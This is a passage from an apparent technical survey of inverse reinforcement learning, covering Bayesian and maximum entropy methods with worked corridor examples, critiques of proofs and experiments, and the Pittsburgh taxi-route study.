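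The second test was a sailing problem in which a boat had to reach its destination as quickly as possible, in a changing wind, on a lake with 4 by 4 waypoints. The reward had six features. Policies learned with natural gradients chose the wrong action in significantly fewer states than those learned with the 2004 algorithm. Sailing straight into the wind had a true weight of −100,000, while the other weights were between −1 and −4. On so small a lake, a weight of −1,000 would almost certainly have produced the same routes, so one could hardly infer the true value from the behavior. In both tests, the researchers scored only the policies, although they knew the true weights and could have compared them with the learned ones.

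### When no reward fits the demonstration

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behavior both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They thought this was quite common, either because people behave imperfectly or because the planner's model omits some of what affects their choices.

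Slack ensures that the optimization still has a solution, but the solution may be a bad one. Suppose a driver crosses a field of uniform grass and goes around a pond on the left, which takes 12 squares, when going around on the right takes only 10. If each square carries a penalty of c, the demonstrated route's total penalty is 2c higher than the other's, so no positive c makes it the better route. If the right-hand route has a loss of 10, one for each of its squares, the slack is 10 + 2c, which is smallest when c is zero. The method therefore favors the zero reward here, even though it penalizes that reward with a slack of 10.

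*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes the same problem in practice. Experts often took slightly longer routes than necessary through similar terrain, and each such example pushed the cost of that terrain towards zero. The planner required positive costs, so they never reached zero, but they fell far enough to spoil the fit to other, better demonstrations.

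Silver and colleagues proposed two remedies. One gives the demonstrated and planned routes equal total influence on each update, so that a longer route through uniform terrain no longer lowers the terrain's cost. In their example, this raised the cost of grass by about 12% and allowed the planner to reproduce a second demonstration that it had missed. The other remedy treats the demonstration as a sign that the best route lies within a narrow strip around it. In an example where the drawn routes passed slightly too close to trees, this tripled the average cost of the trees. The second remedy makes the problem non-convex, so the search can end at a poor solution, but they found that using several demonstrations prevented this in practice.

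The second remedy relies on the assumption that the drawn route is close to the one the person intended. Plain slack doesn't require that assumption, but it only measures how badly a demonstration fits. It can't show whether the driver made a mistake or had a reason that the features don't capture, such as a better view on the left side of the pond. More flexible rewards can help if the reason lies in some combination of the recorded features, but not if the sensors recorded nothing about the view. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended maximum margin planning to learn more flexible rewards through boosting, which builds a complex function out of many simple ones.

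Even when the detour is a plain mistake, slack measures how badly it fits, not how probable it was. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximum margin planning can predict a new path but can't compute the probability of a demonstrated one. An analyst therefore can't use it to judge whether a detour of two squares is an ordinary slip or strong evidence that the driver dislikes the right-hand side.

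## 2007 to 2011: a probability distribution over rewards

Bayesian methods give every candidate reward a probability instead of choosing one. The analyst starts with two assumptions about the demonstrator, either of which can be wrong: how probable each reward was before any observations (the prior), and how probable the observed actions would be if the demonstrator had that reward (the likelihood).

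### Utilities inferred from choices

A precursor, *Learning an Agent’s Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001), appeared a year after Ng and Russell's paper. It uses decision trees, which lay out a person's options, the chance events that may follow and the possible outcomes. According to *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), the method turns each observed choice into inequalities, because a rational agent's choice must have at least as high an expected utility as the alternatives. For example, if a patient turns down an operation with a 90% chance of full recovery (utility 1) and a 10% chance of death (utility 0), living with the illness must have a utility of at least 0.9 for this patient.

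The inequalities leave a range of possible utilities. Utilities of 0.91 and 0.99 both fit the patient's refusal, for example, but one may be more common than the other. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable and estimating its distribution from a database of partially elicited utility functions.

Strict inequalities do not allow for mistakes by the agent. As Hansen and colleagues point out, if an agent makes different choices in the same situation, either the options are equally good or the agent has changed its behavior.

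### A demonstrator that makes mistakes

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In their example, a demonstrator keeps returning to a state s₁, where its action has a 40% chance of leading back to s₁ and a 30% chance each of leading to s₂ or s₃. The demonstrator may value s₁ itself, or it may go there only for the chance of reaching s₂ or s₃.

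They assumed that the demonstrator tries to maximize its total reward and follows a fixed policy, but sometimes fails to choose the best action. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b)),

where Q*(s, a) is again the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Neu and Szepesvári used the same formula that year to smooth an optimization problem. For Ramachandran and Amir, it described how the demonstrator errs: costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A demonstrator that chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number α expresses the analyst's confidence in the demonstrator, and when α is 0, all actions are equally likely.

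The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all observed actions. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior to get the posterior, which is the probability of each reward after the observations:

P(R | observations) ∝ P(observations | R) · P(R).

The observations can come from a few incomplete runs, so the analyst doesn't need the demonstrator's whole policy.

### Likelihoods in the corridor

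With two actions, the probability of going right is 1/(1 + exp(−αg)), where g is the advantage of right over left. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state corridor goes right once in each state, and the analyst sets α to 2. Under "seek state 3", the values of the states are ½, 1 and 2. In state 1, right leads to a value of 1 and left to a value of ½. Discounting halves the difference, so g is ¼. Similarly, g is ¾ in state 2 and ½ in state 3.

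| Reward | Right in state 1 | Right in state 2 | Right in state 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 27% | 18% | 38% | 0.02 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.125 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 73% | 73% | 50% | 0.27 |
| (0.4, 0, 1) | 52% | 75% | 73% | 0.29 |
| (0, 0.4, 1) | 67% | 79% | 65% | 0.34 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 62% | 82% | 73% | 0.37 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 73% | 95% | 88% | 0.61 |

The reward (1, 0, 0) makes going left optimal. Ng and Russell's condition would exclude this reward, but in the probabilistic model it is only about twenty times less likely than "seek state 3", because the demonstrator could have made three mistakes in a row.

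The zero reward now implies that the demonstrator chooses at random, which the analyst can test. If the demonstrator goes right ten times in each state, "seek state 3" becomes about 55,000 times as likely as the zero reward. The ratio depends on α. If α were 0, every reward would imply random choice, so the analyst can't tell from behavior whether an agent wants nothing or wants something and acts at random.

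The last reward in the table is "seek state 3" multiplied by 2, minus 1. Subtracting 1 makes no difference, but doubling the reward doubles every g, which has the same effect as doubling α. The observations can therefore identify only the product of α and the reward's scale, so a demonstrator with strong preferences and poor judgment can behave exactly like one with weak preferences and good judgment. For a fixed α, the reward's scale affects how often the demonstrator errs, although it would not change the behavior of an optimal demonstrator.

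An analyst who guesses α may also reach the wrong conclusion about preferences. Suppose all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally probable beforehand. After the three observations, the most probable reward is (−1, −1, 1) if α is 2, but about (−1, −0.6, 1) if α is 4. Once the wall separates states 2 and 3, an agent with the first reward is indifferent between states 1 and 2, while an agent with the second goes to state 2.

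Under this model, behavior also gives evidence about how strong a preference is. An optimal demonstrator's behavior wouldn't show whether it prefers state 1 or state 2, but a Boltzmann-rational one with the reward (0.4, 0, 1) would go left from state 1 almost half the time. After ten moves to the right in each state, (0, 0.4, 1) is about five times as likely as (0.4, 0, 1). This evidence comes entirely from the assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues soon objected to modeling noise one action at a time, and later researchers tested what happens when people err in other ways.

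### Priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors for different kinds of problem. The first four treat each state's reward r as independent of the rewards of other states.

| Prior | Density for one state's reward | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −R_max and R_max | Nothing known except the range |
| Gaussian | Proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have negligible rewards |
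| Laplacian | Proportional to exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta | Proportional to 1/√(r(R_max − r)) | Planning problems with a few goal states |

The Beta density is highest near 0 and near R_max. The paper's version is also symmetric, so it makes high rewards about as likely as low ones, which doesn't suit a problem with only a few goals.

The fifth prior comes from the Ising model of magnetism and links neighboring states. The logarithm of its density is, up to a constant,

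−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbors. With this sign convention, a negative J makes neighbors likely to have similar rewards, and H shifts all rewards up or down.

None of the four independent priors gives the zero reward any probability, because a continuous density assigns probability zero to any single point. Even the uniform prior, which an analyst might choose because it seems neutral, therefore assumes that the demonstrator cares about something. To test for indifference, the analyst has to give it some prior probability. If indifference and "seek state 3" each start at 50%, the three observations in the corridor reduce the probability of indifference to 25%.

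### Acting on the average reward

Someone with a posterior over rewards must still choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward has the lowest average loss. The loss from a policy π is V*(R) − V^π(R). Since V*(R) is the same for every policy, minimizing the average loss means maximizing the average value V^π(R). For a fixed policy, this value is (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, which is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

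Suppose "seek state 3", "avoid state 1" and (0.4, 0, 1) are the only candidates in the corridor, and each has a prior probability of one third. After the three observations, their probabilities are 40%, 29% and 31%. The mean reward is about (−0.16, 0, 0.71), so after the wall goes up the best policy is to go to state 2. The most probable candidate, "seek state 3", can't settle that choice because it gives states 1 and 2 the same reward. Going to state 2 is a mistake if the true reward is (0.4, 0, 1), but on average it loses less reward than going to state 1.

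Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every norm of the losses across states, but their argument covers only the sum, and the claim is false for the Euclidean norm. Suppose two rewards are equally probable, and an agent starts in one of two states and makes a single choice. In the first state, option A is better by 1 under the first reward, and option B by 2 under the second. In the second state, option C is better by 20 under the first reward, and option D by 10 under the second. The mean reward favors B and C, which give an average Euclidean loss of ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, but A and C give ½√(2² + 10²), or about 5.1. The theorem still holds for the case that matters most in practice, expected performance from a known starting state.

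### The 2000 program as a special case

Ramachandran and Amir also claimed that the 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator is optimal and its policy is fully known. The algorithm's L1 penalty would then correspond to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. They omitted the proof, and the equivalence is only approximate in the corridor.

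With two actions, the logarithm of the probability of one observation is −log(1 + exp(−αg)). For small αg this is close to −log 2 + αg/2, so the total rises in proportion to the sum of the gaps. The Laplacian prior subtracts a fixed amount per unit of reward, as the linear program does. But as the gaps widen, the log likelihood levels off, while the gap term in the linear program's objective keeps growing at the same rate. With α = 2 and the penalty that corresponds to λ = 1.5, the most probable reward is about (0, 0, 0.97), whereas the linear program returns (−1, 0, 1). After the wall goes up, these rewards again differ on whether state 2 is better than state 1.

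With more than two actions, the approximation compares the demonstrated action with the average of all actions, while the linear program compares it with the next best action. The two therefore match most closely when there are only two actions and the demonstrator is nearly random, even though the theorem concerns an optimal demonstrator.

### PolicyWalk and its proof

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random point on a grid of possible rewards and computes the best policy for that reward. In each step, it picks a neighboring reward at random and checks whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, it updates the policy with policy iteration, a standard planning method, which usually takes only a few rounds. PolicyWalk moves to the new reward if that reward is more probable than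 the current one. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

They proved that under a uniform prior the number of steps needed grows only as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. The proof treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant and drops it, but the denominator depends on the reward. Without it, the score of a reward in the corridor is exp(α Σ Q*(s, right)). The sum is 6 for (1, 1, 1), 3.5 for (0, 0, 1) and 1 for (−1, −1, 1), so the score ranks these rewards in the opposite order from the table of likelihoods. A sampler that used this score would favor rewards that are high everywhere.

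The omission can be repaired because the theorem requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N. With rewards this small, all actions in a state have nearly the same value, so the log likelihood, including the denominator, varies by at most a constant over the whole range of rewards. The same argument then gives the same rate with different constants.

The condition on R_max limits the theorem more, although Ramachandran and Amir say that it is not really a restriction because one can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards. Shrinking the rewards while α stays fixed makes the assumed demonstrator less reliable. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.9, α = 2 and R_max = 0.001, no two actions can differ in value by more than 0.02. A demonstrator with two actions would then choose the better one at most 51% of the time. If α grows to compensate, the bound on the number of steps grows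 exponentially with N. The guarantee of fast sampling therefore covers only demonstrators that choose almost at random in each state.

### Random environments and adventure games

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with the 2000 algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. The demonstrations came from two agents, one that learned by trial and error but stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward, and its policies lost less value.

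The 2000 algorithm assumes an optimal demonstrator, and neither demonstrator was optimal, so the comparison favored a method that allows for mistakes. But neither was designed to be Boltzmann-rational, so the Bayesian method tolerated at least some error in its own model. Distance from the true reward is a less informative measure, because it also counts differences in scale and baseline that don't affect behavior.

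They tested the distribution itself on an MDP with 16 states. From the rewards they generated, they kept those under which the demonstrator had produced the same trajectory, and compared them with samples from the posterior. In scatter plots for two states, the two sets looked very similar. This directly checks how well the method represents ambiguity, although only by eye and on a small problem.

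In another experiment, an agent explored dungeons to collect treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Each state recorded the agent's position and facts such as whether it had a key or a door was locked. States that differ in only one of these facts often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. Inference with the Ising prior, which can represent this similarity, recovered the rewards significantly better than inference with the uniform or Gaussian prior.

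### The mean or the most probable reward

In their 2011 paper *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argued for reporting the most probable reward rather than the mean. If the demonstrated policy is optimal under each of a set of rewards, it is also optimal under their average. But the Boltzmann model gives some probability to every reward, including those under which the policy isn't optimal, so the policy may not be optimal under the mean.

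Their example has five states in a row with true rewards (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right 60% of the time and left otherwise, and the other returns to the first state. The optimal policy always tries to move right, and the observer sees this action in every state. The observer knows all the rewards except those of the first and last states. With Gaussian priors centered on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses to stay in the first state whenever it is there, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy.

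Choi and Kim stress that they set the prior mean to the true reward. But they also restricted rewards to between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 1, this moves the actual prior means to about 0.47 for the first state and 0.54 for the last, so the two states were expected to be nearly equally good. The demonstrator also made no mistakes, while the model allowed for them. If the prior and α are correct, the mean reward gives the best policy on average, even if it contradicts some of the demonstrator's actions, because those actions may be mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir had objected to using the most probable reward because a posterior usually has several separate peaks, and the highest may not be typical.

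Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids, using ten runs of 50 steps from an optimal demonstrator. They drew the true feature weights from a Gaussian distribution. The table shows their results for grids of 24 by 24 squares with 36 or 144 features.

| Prior | Estimate | Error in weights (36 / 144 features) | Policy loss (36 / 144 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Mean | 3.27 / 5.67 | 1.38 / 0.80 |
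| Uniform | Most probable | 4.45 / 8.46 | 0.13 / 0.57 |
| True Gaussian | Mean | 0.86 / 1.36 | 2.21 / 0.54 |
| True Gaussian | Most probable | 0.83 / 1.30 | 0.16 / 0.45 |

They concluded that the most probable reward was consistently better on both measures. This is true with the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior the mean had more accurate weights. The choice of prior affected the weights much more than the choice of estimate did. Setting every weight to zero would have given a typical error of about 1.9 with 36 features and 3.8 with 144, which is less than the error of either estimate with the uniform prior. Policies based on those inaccurate weights could still perform well.

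A car race showed a similar difference. The fast driver's true weights were 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed on the track and 0 for everything else. The weight on speed was 0.32 in the mean reward and 0.29 in the most probable reward. Both also gave leaving the track a weight of about −0.2, when its true weight was 0. The driver reached the goal in about 20 steps, the policy for the most probable reward in 25, and the policy for the mean in 33. Both rewards weighted speed about three times too heavily, which increased the reward for staying on the track longer.

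Choi and Kim also rewrote most of the earlier algorithms as searches for a most probable reward. They treated each algorithm's measure of how well a reward fits the behavior as a log likelihood, and the penalty that some algorithms include as a prior. For example, maximum margin planning without its added loss corresponds to a Gaussian prior. But the likelihood need not describe how any demonstrator acts. In Syed and Schapire's game, a reward's fit is the smallest lead that its best policy has over the demonstrator on any feature, so a reward counts as more likely the more its best policy outdoes the demonstrator. This may be useful for finding a policy, but it doesn't explain the demonstrator's behavior.

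### Leaving the reliability of the demonstrator open

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) placed a joint prior on rewards and policies. The analyst specifies how probable each reward is, and then how probable each policy is for an agent with that reward. In their main version, the policy is again Boltzmann-rational, but α is unknown and has its own prior. The sampler draws a reward and a value of α, computes the resulting policy, and accepts or rejects all three together according to how well they explain the observations.

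They thought the exponential term in PolicyWalk was an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the 2007 approach. Their version makes the assumption explicit and lets an analyst replace it, for instance with a prior on how far the policy is from optimal. This version still doesn't remove the ambiguity between α and the scale of the reward. In the corridor, (0, 0, ½) with α = 4 predicts the same behavior as (0, 0, 1) with α = 2, so the priors on α and the reward determine how the posterior divides their product between them.

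Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on random MDPs and mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. Its policies scored higher on the demonstrator's reward than the demonstrator's own policy did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. This is possible because the method treats some actions as errors and doesn't repeat them. The linear program of 2000, PolicyWalk and the game algorithm did not improve on the demonstrator on average. However, the demonstrators chose their actions by exactly the rule the method assumed, so the test doesn't show how well it handles other kinds of mistake. The researchers presented the method as a way to learn preferences, but they scored only the policies.

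### How people infer goals

Psychologists developed the same model to describe what people do when they watch each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that an observer assumes others act more or less rationally and works backwards from their actions to their goals. Their longer paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), reported three experiments on inferring current goals, inferring earlier goals and predicting future actions.

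Their models all used the Boltzmann formula for the likelihood but had different priors on goals. The researchers illustrated the difference with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back. The first prior assumes a single fixed goal, so only noise can explain the turn. A second allows goals to change, so she may have changed her mind. A third allows intermediate goals, such as posting a letter on the way. They also tested a rule of thumb that the goal is whichever object the person has just moved towards.

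In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked locations. They learned that each dot was an alien heading for a goal, and rated how likely each location was to be that goal. The model that allowed goals to change predicted these ratings best, with α set to 2 and a 25% chance of a new goal after each move.

Participants took into account what the dot could have done. When it went around a solid wall on a route that suited two goals equally well, they rated both goals as likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one of these goals, they lowered their rating for that goal as soon as the dot went around the wall. The dot's path was the same in both cases, so a rule based on its latest movement can't explain the difference.

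These experiments support the Boltzmann model as a description of observers, but not of the people being observed, since the researchers drew the paths themselves and there was no real goal to recover. The instructions also removed much of the ambiguity by telling participants that every alien had a goal, which rules out the zero reward. The models assumed that the goal was one of the three marked locations.

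### Faster samplers

Later work mostly made the posterior faster to compute. PolicyWalk has to find the best policy for every new reward it considers. ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead proposes values and computes the reward from them with a single application of the Bellman equation. In the corridor, the values (½, 1, 2) give r₁ = ½ − ½·1 = 0, r₂ = 1 − ½·2 = 0 and r₃ = 2 − ½·2 = 1. Each step of this calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use gradients to make long moves towards other probable rewards instead of small random moves.

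The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, where the count of effective samples corrects for the similarity of successive samples. The middle row is for a version of PolicyWalk that also uses slopes.

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

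On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the rewards that PolicyWalk and ValueWalk sampled. ValueWalk reaches the same posterior faster, but it still assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. It also works with continuous states. On three standard control tasks, it reached nearly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a 2021 method that fits a distribution of a fixed shape. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

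AVRIL's speed comes partly from using a single estimate of the values, which makes its posterior too narrow. On the smallest grid, where the demonstrator walked to a goal worth 10 and avoided a square worth −30, AVRIL assigned extremely low probability to both true rewards. ValueWalk's samples for the goal included high rewards and mildly negative ones. The negative ones appeared only alongside negative rewards elsewhere, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the demonstrator might have gone there only to escape the other squares.

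## 2008 to 2010: maximum entropy

Apprenticeship learning had removed the need to find the demonstrator's reward, but in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that matching feature expectations is also ambiguous. Many policies, or mixtures of policies, can match the demonstrator's feature expectations. They all earn the same reward as the demonstrator but predict different behavior. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. The calculation also produces a reward function, which one can treat either as a by-product of cautious prediction or as an estimate of what the demonstrator wants.

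### What the feature counts leave open

Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state corridor starts in state 1 and makes two moves, with no discounting. Each state has its own feature, so a path's feature counts are how many times it visits each state. The demonstrator makes some mistakes, and the observer sees ten runs.

| Path | Visits to states 1, 2 and 3 | Demonstrated runs | Maximum entropy probability |
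|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 60% |
| Right, left | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 15% |
| Left, right | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Left, left | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 10% |

The average run makes 1.5 visits to state 1, 0.9 to state 2 and 0.6 to state 3. Only the first path reaches state 3, so any distribution with these averages must give that path 60% and the last path 10%. The two middle paths can share the other 30% in any proportion, because their counts are the same. Every such division gives the same average reward as the demonstrator's runs, whatever the reward of each state. Maximum entropy divides the 30% equally.

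The ten runs do contain evidence about the division, since the demonstrator three times went right and then left, and never went left and then right. This evidence is lost because the method uses only the average counts. Ziebart and colleagues describe their distribution as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires", and the constraint applies only to the features.

### From entropy to an exponential formula

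The entropy of a distribution over paths is

H(P) = −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

It is zero if one path is certain and largest if all paths are equally likely. Write f_ζ for the feature counts of a path ζ, and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximize H(P) subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and ν for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

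−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + ν = 0.

The logarithm of a path's probability is therefore θ·f_ζ plus a constant, which gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ).

If the multipliers θ are reward weights, then θ·f_ζ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. In the corridor, the weights (0, log 1.5, log 4), or about (0, 0.41, 1.39), reproduce the table. The exponentials of the four path rewards are 6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 10. The distribution is unique, but adding a constant to all three weights leaves it unchanged because every path visits three states.

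An analyst can reach the same weights without mentioning entropy. Suppose the analyst assumes the exponential formula from the outset and looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log probability of a demonstration is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature counts, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ.

The gradient of the log-likelihood L is zero exactly when the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrated ones. L is concave, so any such point is a maximum. Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy therefore have the same solution within this family of distributions. By contrast, searches using the Bayesian models of 2007 can have several local optima.

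Because the features match, the 2004 guarantee also applies here. In a 2007 workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues stressed that it holds even if the demonstrations do not determine the exact reward. But it covers the noisy distribution over paths, not the optimal policy for the weights θ. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor actually valued only state 1, with a reward of 1 per visit. Its clumsy runs would earn 1.5 on average, and so would the learned distribution, but always going right, which is optimal for θ, would earn only 1.

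If the demonstrator never errs, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, as it did with Neu and Szepesvári's method. Allowing for uncertainty in the feature averages helps. If the analyst knows the average of feature k only to within β_k, the solution maximizes L(θ) − Σ_k β_k|θ_k|, a result that Ziebart and colleagues take from Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire. Unlike the λ of the 2000 program, the strength of this penalty follows from the precision of the data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

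### Backward and forward passes

The corridor has four paths of two moves but over a million of twenty, so listing them soon becomes impossible. A backward pass adds up their exponentials without listing them. Let Z_n(s) be the sum over all ways to continue from state s with n moves left:

Z_0(s) = exp(r(s)), and Z_(n+1)(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ_a Z_n(s′),

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. With the fitted weights, the exponentials of the three rewards are 1, 1.5 and 4.

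| Moves left | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | | |

Each action's probability is its share of the sum. With two moves left, the agent goes right from state 1 with probability 7.5/10, or 75%. With one move left, it goes right from state 1 with probability 60% and from state 2 with probability 80%.

The forward pass uses these probabilities to compute how likely the agent is to be in each state. After one move it is in state 1 with probability 25% and in state 2 with probability 75%. After two moves the probabilities for the three states are 25%, 15% and 60%. Summed over the start and both moves, the expected visits are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which match the demonstrated visits, so the gradient is zero. If the search had started with a reward of zero everywhere, the expected visits would have been 2, 0.75 and 0.25. A step along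 the gradient (−0.5, 0.15, 0.35) would have lowered the reward of state 1 and raised the other two.

Without a time limit or discounting, Z can be infinite even if every reward is negative. With two choices at each step there are 2ⁿ paths of n steps, so Z is finite only if the reward per step is below −log 2, or about −0.69. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z is finite at the fitted weights if every demonstration ends after finitely many steps.

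### Three equal routes

Ziebart and colleagues used a small road map to show how their model differs from the Boltzmann model of 2007, which models noise in each action separately. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and fork later, while route 3 is separate from the start. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-level model, both roads out of A lead to an equally good route, so the driver takes each road half the time. The fork then splits the shared road's half between routes 1 and 2, which gives them 25% each and leaves route 3 with 50%.

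In the action-level model, a worse route can be more probable than the best one. If route 1 is better than the others by 0.2 and α is 1, the model gives route 1 a probability of 30% and route 3 a probability of 45%. The maximum entropy model gives route 1 38% and the others 31% each. The action-level model lowers the probability of paths through places with many branches, an effect that researchers in language processing had already encountered and called label bias.

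The choice of model also affects the inferred preferences. If a driver takes each route 100 times, the driver likes all three equally under the maximum entropy model. Under the action-level model, route 3 must be worse by log 2, or about 0.69, because the driver takes the shared road two thirds of the time. If the driver instead makes 75 trips on each of routes 1 and 2 and 150 on route 3, there is no preference under the action-level model, but route 3 is better by 0.69 under the maximum entropy model.

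The maximum entropy model gives equally rewarding routes equal probability, so its predictions depend on what counts as a separate route. Suppose routes 1 and 2 differ only in the side on which they pass a traffic island. The model still predicts that the driver will take the street they share two thirds of the time, and a second island would raise this to four fifths. A driver who picks a street first and a side of the island later would behave as the action-level model predicts. Which model describes drivers correctly is an empirical question.

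### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For their main test, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Their map of the Pittsburgh road network had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features recorded the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. The same weights applied to every trip, regardless of destination. The researchers fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and compared its predicted routes with the routes taken on 7,403 other trips.

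| Model | Distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Action-level model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route with the action-level model's costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, the gap in log probability means that maximum entropy gave a typical route almost three times the probability that the action-level model did. This gap is less certain because, to save time, the researchers fitted their model by comparing each route only with a limited set of reasonably good ones. If they also computed the probabilities over that set, each route's probability would be higher than if they had included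 all routes. The paper also describes the routes behind these figures as training data in one place and as withheld data in another.

None of these measures compares the learned reward with the drivers' true reward, which nobody knows. A rule that always picks the fastest route matched 72% of the distance without learning anything from the drivers. Fast roads also tend to have several lanes, so one could shift some of the reward from speed to lanes and still predict nearly the same routes. The fitted weights combine 25 people into a "collective utility function", which may not describe any one of them. The weights also include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment. Drivers may really dislike moving between short streets, but the researchers mention only that the penalty helps discourage routes made of many short roads, so it may be a correction to the model.

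A partial route can leave a driver's destination similarly ambiguous. For a driver heading west, the model gave three eastern destinations very low probability because the route so far would have been an inefficient way to reach them. It divided the remaining probability between two other destinations based mainly on how often drivers went to each place, not on the route.

### When actions have random results

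The derivation so far assumes that the agent controls its path completely. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the result of every possible action in advance. Each draw turns the MDP into a deterministic one, to which the exponential formula applies, and the full model averages over all draws. This average is generally too hard to compute. They therefore assumed that the randomness has little effect on behavior and that Z is the same for every draw, which gives

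P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ) × Π_t P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t).

Gleave and Toyer use an example simplified from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, to show what can go wrong. A driver can take a long road that always reaches the goal, worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in an outcome worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives the long road a weight of e, the successful shortcut ½e, and the failed shortcut almost zero. It therefore predicts that the driver will take the shortcut successfully on a third of all trips and hardly ever fail, which is impossible because the shortcut fails half the time. With a small enough discount factor, the formula predicts the shortcut more often than the long road, because the shortcut reaches the goal sooner.

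This also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the driver always takes the long road because the shortcut is dangerous. Making the shortcut's bad outcome worse hardly changes the model's prediction, since that outcome already has almost no weight. Fitting the behavior therefore requires a higher reward for the long road itself, and an analyst would conclude that the driver enjoys it.

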